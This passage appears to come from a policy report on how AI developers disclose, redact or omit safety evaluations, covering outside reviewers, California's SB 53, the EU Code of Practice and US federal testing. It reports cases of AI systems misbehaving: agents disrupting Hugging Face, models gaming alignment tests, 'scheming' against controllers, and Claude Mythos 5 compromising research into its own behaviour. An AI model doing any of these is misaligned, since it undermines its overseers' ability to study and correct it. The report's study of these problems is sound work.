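| SecureBio, announced October 2026 | Material for a narrowly scoped review of one chapter | Approval of the whole publication |

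A favourable review from SecureBio would need more caution than one from METR's embedded team, however good SecureBio's biologists are, because readers might never see an unfavourable review if Anthropic refused to approve it.

A developer can alter a review in ways that a rule about redactions does not cover. After autonomous AI agents disrupted the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine. The researchers said that the main conclusions remained. But a change of emphasis can make a finding look minor without removing any of it, so an attestation should disclose such edits too.

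METR has been more specific about its work on OpenAI's GPT-5. One of its staff, Lucas Sato, listed what had been removed from the public evaluation: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He gave the list in reply to a forum comment, which most readers of the evaluation would never see.

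### Dependence on the developer

A reviewer can see only what a developer shows it, and the developer usually also decides whom to invite. Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to a contract that Reuters saw. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent evaluation, broad access and protection from company retaliation.

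Refusing payment makes a reviewer only partly independent of the developer. METR relies on donations and takes no fees from developers, although they give it access to their models and tokens to run them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million in six months, so it could manage without some of the free tokens. Losing access would be much harder, because METR would have no unredacted report to review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but this doesn't address their dependence on access.

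METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public several times, most seriously when it disputed whether the company's models were still below the early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR is not simply a mouthpiece, but weaker evidence about the review system as a whole, because these public criticisms would not include a review that a developer blocked or that a reviewer softened to avoid being blocked.

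The terms of the March review partly guarded against this. Anthropic could veto publication, but it let METR tell the public throughout that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, readers would have known about it and had reason to suspect the worst, as they do when a developer admits to running a test but withholds the score. A veto is much more dangerous if the reviewer has to keep the engagement secret. Softened wording is harder to guard against, because readers see only the finished text.

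Anthropic's tiers give reviewers a further incentive to be agreeable. The company said that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Even if Anthropic means to decide fairly, SecureBio knows that the company it is reviewing will decide whether to promote it. It would be better to fix the conditions for promotion in advance and base them on security and competence. Developers could also commit to a period of access that they cannot cut short because of a finding, and let the reviewer say publicly if they do. Regulators with a legal right to unredacted reports would not need an invitation.

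### Trust in place of evidence

Readers of an independent review still have to accept a judgement without seeing the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to rely on such reviews for the risk of humans losing control of AI. Companies do not make structured claims that an auditor could simply verify or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught a model to game them. Cotra argues that outsiders cannot develop the standards an audit would need if they cannot see the evidence.

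Her objection applies to some extent to METR, where she works, although she wrote in a personal capacity. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it showed. METR's team also had some internal disagreements. Another group with the same data might well have reached a different conclusion, and readers cannot tell how likely that is.

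Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a serious reason, but also a convenient one for a company that was about to go public, and the redactions also protect its lead over competitors.

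Cotra's objection is much weaker when the reviewer attests to a plain fact, such as whether Anthropic ran a certain test or whether a passage labelled as intellectual property contains any. Settling these questions takes little judgement, and two competent reviewers would almost always agree. Readers therefore lose little by trusting the reviewer's answers, which would show whether a missing evaluation was withheld or never run. Readers lose much more by trusting a reviewer who has to weigh ambiguous evidence about how dangerous a model is. In that case the developer should publish as much of the evidence as it safely can and give the rest to at least two reviewers who reach their conclusions separately.

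## What laws and codes require developers to disclose

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in March 2025, its critics accused it of breaking a promise, not a law. Since then California has passed a statute on safety reporting, the EU has published a code of practice that developers can sign, and the US government has set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. Five questions show how much each of them helps a reader who finds a result missing:

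1. Must the developer run the test?
2. If it did not run the test, must it disclose that?
3. If it removed something from the published document, must it mark the removal?
4. Must it give a reason?
5. Who sees the full version?

A hypothetical case makes the requirements easier to compare. A developer's published policy commits it to running five tests of whether each new model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. It runs four of them on its latest model and skips the fifth because of a deadline. Its staff also run an extra test outside the policy and get a worrying result. The system card reports reassuring scores from three of the promised tests. It leaves out the fourth score, which was also worrying, and does not mention the skipped test or the extra one.

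### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, signed on 29 September 2025, applies to *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who releases one must publish a short transparency report by the time of the release. The report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but need not include test results. Only a *large frontier developer*, one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore release a frontier model without publishing any safety results.

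A large developer must summarize the assessments "conducted pursuant to" its *framework* (its published policy on catastrophic risk), their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card can contain these summaries. They are due when the developer makes the model available to others, unless it does so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Under such a rule, calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" would hardly have excused releasing it without a card.

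The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes much of what a system card contains. It covers only the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers the tests in the example but not tests for graphic content. It also seems to exclude tests of how much a model helps a human hacker, because it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts largely alone.

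SB 53 does not require any particular test. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds and the use of outside assessors, and then follow its own description. In the example, skipping the fifth test broke the law because the developer's framework had promised it. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", the developer could have skipped the test without an obvious breach, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the change and its justification, so it could drop a test, release the model and explain the change weeks later.

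Skipping the test was unlawful, but the developer does not have to mention it in its transparency report, because the rules for those reports cover only assessments "conducted". Outside testing is an exception. The report must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, so a developer that used none seems obliged to say so. California has given legal force to something like the "if at all" in the Seoul promise.

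A test that the developer ran but left out is a harder case, because it is unclear whether a developer "redacts" a test under SB 53 by never writing about it. The law allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that redacts information "in a document" must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

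A company's lawyer could argue that the law's redaction rules do not cover a test that was never in a draft of the system card, because redacting usually means removing something from an existing text. The law also asks only for summaries, and every summary leaves things out. If that argument is right, a developer must explain why it redacted a single sentence but can omit a whole test without explaining why or keeping the result.

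The structure of the law makes it safer for a developer to mention a test that it leaves out of its report. A large developer must summarise its framework assessments and their results, so a report that omits one is incomplete unless the law excuses the gap. The obvious excuse is the permission to redact, but a developer that redacts must describe what is missing. Any other omission breaches the duty to summarise. The developer could stay completely silent only if a sentence such as "we withheld one cyber test for security reasons" would itself do harm, which will rarely be true.

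Developers have a better argument based on the word "assessment", which the law does not define. It could mean a single test or the company's overall judgement of cyber risk, for which the tests are only evidence. If it means the overall judgement, the developer in the example might comply by reporting that it assessed cyber risk and what it concluded, even if it left out one of the tests behind that conclusion. The law is even less likely to cover the extra test, because the developer did not run it under its framework.

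The ban on misleading statements fills part of this gap. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Silence alone is probably not a statement. But if the system card claimed that "our cyber tests raised no concerns", the omitted test and the extra test would make that claim false, and the skipped test would make "we followed our framework" false. The ban does not apply to statements made reasonably and in good faith. It works best against developers that make many claims, and would be harder to use against a card that gave three scores without comment.

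Nobody outside the company automatically sees an unredacted report. The law names no official who may inspect the information the developer must keep, although the state Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

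Employees may be a better source. A developer may not prevent staff who work on critical safety risks from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority that they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law, or punish them for doing so. The person who ran the omitted test could therefore report the omission, but this protection does not cover telling a newspaper. Only the Attorney General can sue over the reporting duties, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large.

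### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Its safety chapter covers models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones. For each of these models, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees them. In some cases the signatory also publishes a summary.

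The Code goes further than SB 53 in requiring tests. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must assess four specified risks and any other systemic risks it identifies. The four are: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Under the Code, 20 business days or more is an appropriate time for most evaluations, so a signatory cannot easily use its own deadline as an excuse. But the signatory chooses the individual tests. The developer in the example could skip its fifth test if the rest still met the standard, though it could not leave cyber offence untested.

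Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It must also explain the tasks, the scoring and the methods the developer used to bring out the model's full ability. In the example, the omitted test and the extra test would both have to appear, because the duty covers every relevant result, whether or not the developer had promised the test. However, the signatory is the first to judge relevance, and could decide that a test with an unwelcome result was faulty.

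The signatory must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Because the samples are random, the regulator can see ordinary attempts as well as flattering ones. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at full strength, so the AI Office should get a comparison that FAR.AI found most companies were not publishing in 2025.

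None of this requires a signatory to list every test it did not run. The clearest rule on unperformed evaluations concerns outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The second applies if the signatory searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. If no outside evaluator took part, Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to justify in the Model Report how it met the conditions for one of these exceptions. A signatory whose search failed must also take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

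The Code's list of excuses does not include cost, lack of time or a government's request. But the Code does not entitle any particular body to test a model. A signatory that left out the UK AI Security Institute, as Anthropic did before it released Claude Mythos 5.1, would not have to explain why if another qualified evaluator had tested the model for the same risks. When outsiders take part, the signatory must explain its choice of evaluator, describe the access it gave them, and include any of their available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators may instead tell the AI Office directly what access they had, which is a useful check on the developer's account.

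The "similarly safe or safer" exemption formalizes the argument that a similar model already has results. Under Appendix 2, the signatory needs a *safe reference model* that it knows well and has no reason to think unacceptably risky. That model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. The new model must not create any materially different route to harm. It must also score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from negligible differences, and have no other known difference that would materially raise the risk.

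OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". A signatory in the same position would have to support that claim with scores if it wanted the exemption. The exemption's weak point is that a reference model released before July 2025 can qualify by its date, without proof that its developer tested it well. A danger that went untested in the old model may therefore go largely untested in the new one. The harm is limited, because a model no more capable than those of early 2025 is well behind the frontier of late 2026. If a reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it had skipped.

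Under Measure 7.7, signatories must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must be unredacted except where national security laws require otherwise, so signatories cannot remove trade secrets. A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the signatory thinks the risks are acceptable but need not contain the test results, so the AI Office may not have those results for about three weeks after a release. Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, with results, for at least ten years and provide them on request.

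The Code requires far less disclosure to the public than to the AI Office. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and not for a similarly safe or safer model. The summary needs to include only high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards, and the Code does not require them to mark or explain the removals. They may also give their justification for having no outside evaluator only to the AI Office.

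In the example, the AI Office would receive the results of all five tests that the developer ran, while the public might learn only that the developer judged the cyberattack risk acceptable. The European regulator would know more than California's, but the EU's public summary could contain less than a report under SB 53. Europeans can also read any system card that a developer publishes online to comply with California law.

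The Code also protects outsiders who test a model after its release. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules for reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. It also may not delay or block publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

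### The US federal framework

The main federal body that tests AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Department of Commerce. On 5 May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI their new models before release. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were not yet public. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The evaluation count does not show which models CAISI tested.

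Within a week the announcement had disappeared. On 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Reuters could not establish why. In June, unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said that White House officials had told CAISI to take the page down while the government completed an executive order on AI. Officials including the National Cyber Director also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models, so the absence of a CAISI report no longer helps readers guess whether it examined a model.

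The president signed the order on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, so that agencies can assess what the models could do in a cyberattack. Taking part is voluntary. In a statement quoted by PBS, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the benchmark will be classified and that the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models the scheme covers. The order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. Hickok accepts that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but notes that researchers, journalists and smaller companies will not know where the threshold is or how consistently the government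 applies it.

Officials had finished the detailed framework by 1 August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it should set out the rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure and identify the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but, as Axios pointed out, not the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration still had no plans to publish the framework.

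CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework does not require the government or the developer to release the results of a review, or even to disclose that the developer took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. If the government had reviewed the model in the example, the framework would have allowed everyone involved to withhold that fact too.

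Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A Semafor columnist argued that the reviews give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, "something you'd want to keep private anyway". That is a good reason to hide the test tasks and perhaps some scores, but not the scheme's rules or the names of the companies in it, and Altman's disclosure had no obvious ill effect. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to release the framework, according to Semafor.

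The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. This is a strong claim because the framework is voluntary on paper, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is true without the text. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

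The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records that came with the government's letter of 30 October. The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order that the government cites as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may use a covered model before release.

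The index lists the legal exemption the government claims for each record, such as national security, confidential business information or attorney-client privilege. The government also claims the national security exemption for the framework, although the order had not classified it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November. The 28 messages suggest that the government has treated at least one model as covered, but they don't identify it. The freedom of information suit produced more detail about 30 secret documents than the framework requires anyone to disclose about any single test.

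Federal secrecy can also leave gaps in disclosures under the other rules. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a nondisclosure clause might allow the developer to leave a federal test out of its system card. The EU Code accepts redactions that national security laws require, so a developer might have to withhold a classified score from the AI Office too. If its agreement allows, the developer can state that the report omits tests the developer is not free to describe.

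The White House accord that six companies signed in September may add some checking. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that by 31 December the signatories would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The milestones that CNA lists do not include publishing the auditor's findings.

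### The rules compared

The table describes SB 53 as signed in September 2025 and the final EU Code of July 2025. Readers can ask the same questions about other texts, such as New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It is useful to check whether each text requires developers to report only the assessments they conducted, or also those they should have conducted but did not.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | US federal framework |
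|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer run the test? | Only if its own framework promises the test | It must test for each systemic risk, but it chooses the tests | No, taking part is voluntary |
| Must it disclose that it did not run a test? | No, but it must report how far outside evaluators took part | Only if no outside evaluator took part, and only to the AI Office | No |
| Must it mark a removal? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, though a developer could dispute that omitting a whole test counts | Not in the public summary | No |
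| Must it give a reason? | Yes, with the same limit | Not to the public | No |
| Who sees the full version? | The developer, which keeps it for five years | The AI Office, apart from what national security laws require the developer to redact | The agencies involved, and presumably the developer |
| Which results are due in the example? | The four promised tests that the developer ran, if each one counts as an "assessment" | All five tests that it ran for the AI Office, and a high-level description at most for the public | None for the public |

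## How current disclosures report missing evaluations

None of California's law, the EU code and the US federal framework requires developers to tell the public which of their own tests they did not run. Readers depend on what developers volunteer and on the few outsiders who review large numbers of disclosures and count what they find.

### Counting releases

The largest count is SemiAnalysis's review of 857 Chinese models, which covered Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The news site Arab48 describes the method in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis collected 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether anyone could download its weights. It then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results. It counted any number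 or substantive conclusion about harmful output, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

The Indian Express reported that 31 models (3.6%) had a matching result, nine of them by launch day, and that 813 had no safety disclosure. Neither news account explains the remaining 13 models. Presumably the companies had published something about the safety of these models that did not meet the standard, such as a general assurance or a result for another model in the same family.

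The standard was low enough that the 31 models include any whose developer published one figure on rude replies and nothing on weapons. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have met it with five figures on everyday conduct alone.

The standard was strict in another respect, because SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's results to its smaller or later versions. A company that tested only its flagship and published the results would score 100% if it released no other versions, but 10% if it also released nine smaller ones. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these percentages because companies name and count their versions differently.

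The strict rule is still defensible, because a smaller model may refuse harmful requests less reliably than the flagship, and its users have no published result on that. The flagship's score on a test of dangerous knowledge does give a reasonable upper limit for a smaller model that knows less.

The more serious problem, as SemiAnalysis warned, is that the count covers only published results. It shows only that companies tested between 3.6% and 100% of these models. If the Chinese companies behaved like the 100 developers in the earlier example, they would have tested about 7% of their models and withheld roughly half of the results. If they test nearly all their models but don't usually publish, most of the withheld results would be unremarkable.

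The limited other evidence suggests that developers do more testing than the count shows. DeepSeek states in a general document about its models that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests, according to Arab48, but it does not link the statement to results for a particular release. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Other bodies may also hold some results. CAICT, a state research institute, opened its first round of safety assessments for 2026 to Chinese companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A search of the developers' own documents would miss any result that only CAICT holds.

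None of this shows that the tests were good or that they covered the gravest risks. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding seems more telling than the 3.6% figure because it concerns only the strongest models, where such tests matter most, so smaller versions and old research models cannot distort it.

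Chinese law gives developers little reason to change. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess a model's capabilities or publish the assessment. The official safety framework of September 2026 lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators, but does not require any action on them.

Government channels can also replace public ones. Colville reports that Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities found by its model GLM-5.3, and that the company said the list contained only vulnerabilities that were already public. The list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, which now directs readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings.

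SemiAnalysis gave no American figure to compare with the 3.6%. An equally strict count of American releases would include all the minor ones. The American share would be lowered by GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report, and by every small model that shares its flagship's system card without results of its own. It would very likely still be higher than 3.6%, but the size of the difference can't be known until someone applies the same rule to both countries.

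### Comparing flagship models

The Future of Life Institute looks at far fewer models and asks the same questions about each. In late 2025 it summarized what eight developers had published about testing their leading models for four dangers. One was *scheming*, in which a model deceives the people who are supposed to control it or works against them.

| Model | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Automating AI research | Scheming |
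|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biological tests only | Described | Described | Described |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Described, with priority to biology | Described | Described | Described |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Described | Described | Described, with two tasks omitted | Described, with details in a separate paper |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Mentioned without details | Outlined | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
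| xAI's Grok 4 | Described | Described | Not mentioned | Described |
| DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

If the last row counts as three entries, the table has 32, and 15 of them are "Not mentioned". Twelve of those 15 are for the three Chinese companies. "Not mentioned" is a better label than the "None" in the institute's table of human uplift trials, because it describes only what the documents contain, not whether an evaluation was done.

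In the comparison, the institute also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai ran their final safety evaluations on the version they released. A reader could learn that Z.ai had evaluated the released version of GLM-4.6, but not whether any of the evaluations covered these four dangers.

The comparison also went out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded the same industry that winter, used only evidence collected up to 8 November, so it did not cover Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

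A newer edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), adds the French company Mistral and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. One area, "Risk Assessment", covers dangerous-capability tests, human uplift trials and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in this area, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

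The institute graded OpenAI narrowly ahead in this area for its broader set of evaluations and its varied use of outside testers. It credited Anthropic with solid tests of automated research and scheming, and with a real effort to bring out its models' full ability. It criticised xAI's evaluations for "gaping holes (no AI R&D data)", and the same data was missing from the entry for Grok 4 more than half a year earlier. A gap that lasts through several releases is harder to explain by a missed deadline, though xAI could have data it has not published.

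To find out about unpublished work, the institute sent the companies a survey that included six questions on outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Such a survey can reveal the status of an unreported evaluation with very little effort from the developer, and it deserves wider use. But it makes the grades harder to interpret for the four companies that did not answer. The institute grades the assessments that companies have carried out, not their promises. A company that tests in secret and ignores the survey therefore presumably gets the same mark as one that never tests, so a low grade can reflect poor testing, poor reporting, or both.

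### What reported evaluations leave out

A developer can mention a test and still leave out what readers need to understand the score. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, measured this with STREAM, a standard they helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. They scored OpenAI's system card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025 and among the most detailed of the time. The cards predate STREAM, so a low score does not mean that a company broke a commitment.

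For most of the tests, two of the authors separately judged whether the card satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they sent their conclusions to the companies' safety teams for objections. Results varied considerably, even within a single card. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for one with long questions about making a biological weapon. The counts were 11 of 23 for Anthropic's best-documented tests and 5 of 19 for Google's.

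The companies left out different things. For a virology test, for example, Google gave labelled confidence intervals but left out the human experts' scores, while the other two did the reverse. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one of the three cards, eight of them fully. Each company could have improved its card considerably by following its competitors where they reported more.

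On seven criteria, no card earned even partial credit. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: giving an example question, fully describing how the developer tried to bring out the model's ability, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Security may partly explain the missing example questions and methods, but STREAM allows companies to earn credit on these points through an independent body's statement, and none of the three did. The third omission is harder to excuse because a developer can usually name a score that would have worried it without revealing anything dangerous.

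A small omission can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier form, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had said which form it used, and SecureBio published its recommended form only later, so this was hardly concealment, but a reader without specialist knowledge would still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

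In the other example, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed readers that the new model was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because the experts took the harder form of the virology test. It also doesn't prove that Google was wrong to place the model below its alert threshold for these weapons, since answering multiple-choice questions is very different from helping someone build one. But most readers would want to know that the model does about as well as an expert on the tests behind that judgement, and they could not have learned this from the card.

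Three cards from a few months of 2025 cannot represent the industry in late 2026. The authors had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and they urged others to repeat the exercise on newer models.

A more recent study, summarised in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, examined Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It did not test the models.

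It found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on the company's internal testing software or private methods, and others require very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The same was true of much of the industry. Anthropic published these scores in full, but readers have to take them on trust, almost as they would unpublished scores.

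The centre also objected to how the card presented bad news. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to study its own behaviour. Anthropic included this finding, but the centre thought it did so quietly and under a reassuring headline. The researchers saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A count of missing evaluations would not detect results that are disclosed but played down. Anthropic does deserve credit for printing an outside body's unfavourable result, which it could have left out.

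Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about *contamination*, the accidental presence of test questions in a model's training data, although Simula still rated it above OpenAI and Google on this subject. Without those details, readers find it harder to tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. If the public version fails a test, an outside evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability that the safeguard was suppressing. The evaluator would then publish a reassuring result without knowing, or being able to tell readers, that the test had not measured the model's full performance.

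### How developers word a gap

A developer can clearly report a missing evaluation in very few words. The table compares six examples from 2025 and 2026 documents. The examples for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 and Grok 4 are based on the Future of Life Institute's summaries of those models' cards.

| Document | What is missing | Status | Reason | Outside reviewer and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Chemical weapons tests | Not run, either internally or by outsiders | Biological risks take priority | None noted |
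| Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Five passages | Removed and marked | Intellectual property for four, public safety for one | METR, which read the full text |
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant (2026) | Separate chemical tests | Implied | Biological threats can be more severe | None noted |
| Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Two of seven research-engineering tasks | Not run | They need internet access, which Google considers unsafe in such tests | None noted |
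| Meta's card for Llama 4 (2025) | The scope, methods and results of weapons tests | Run, but not reported | None noted | None noted |
| xAI's card for Grok 4 (2025) | Tests of automated AI research | Unknown | None noted | None noted |

Anthropic's entry on chemical tests is a good model for reporting an unperformed evaluation. Anthropic states that it did not run the tests because it considers biological risks much graver. Readers may doubt that this justifies skipping them, but they have the information to judge. Developers commonly group "chemical and biological" risks in one category, and without such a statement, a reader who sees a page of results under that heading will naturally assume they cover both. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant leaves readers to work out that its evidence on chemistry is indirect, which one more sentence would have made clear.

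Google's entry is better still in one way, because its reason is specific enough to check. Someone who knows the seven tasks can confirm that two of them need the internet, and can ask Google whether it has since built an environment where those two would be safe to run. "Biological risks take priority" can't be checked this way, and the company could use it as an excuse indefinitely.

Meta disclosed that it had run expert-designed weapons tests of whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out an attack, but it did not describe their scope or method, or say whether they found a problem. By the following summer, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index, partly because it had published a safety framework with more detail on how it identifies risks, so the Llama 4 disclosure may not reflect its current practice.

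xAI's entry shows why the silent cases are the hardest to act on. A customer who objects to Anthropic's priorities or Meta's secrecy can say so and quote the company. With Grok 4 there is no sentence to quote. The customer would first have to ask xAI whether it had tested the model's ability to automate AI research, and xAI would be under no obligation to reply.

Only Anthropic's sabotage risk report has an entry in every column, and the missing items there were passages in a finished document. No example in the table has a named reviewer for a test that a developer left out entirely, and readers are least able to discover those tests themselves.

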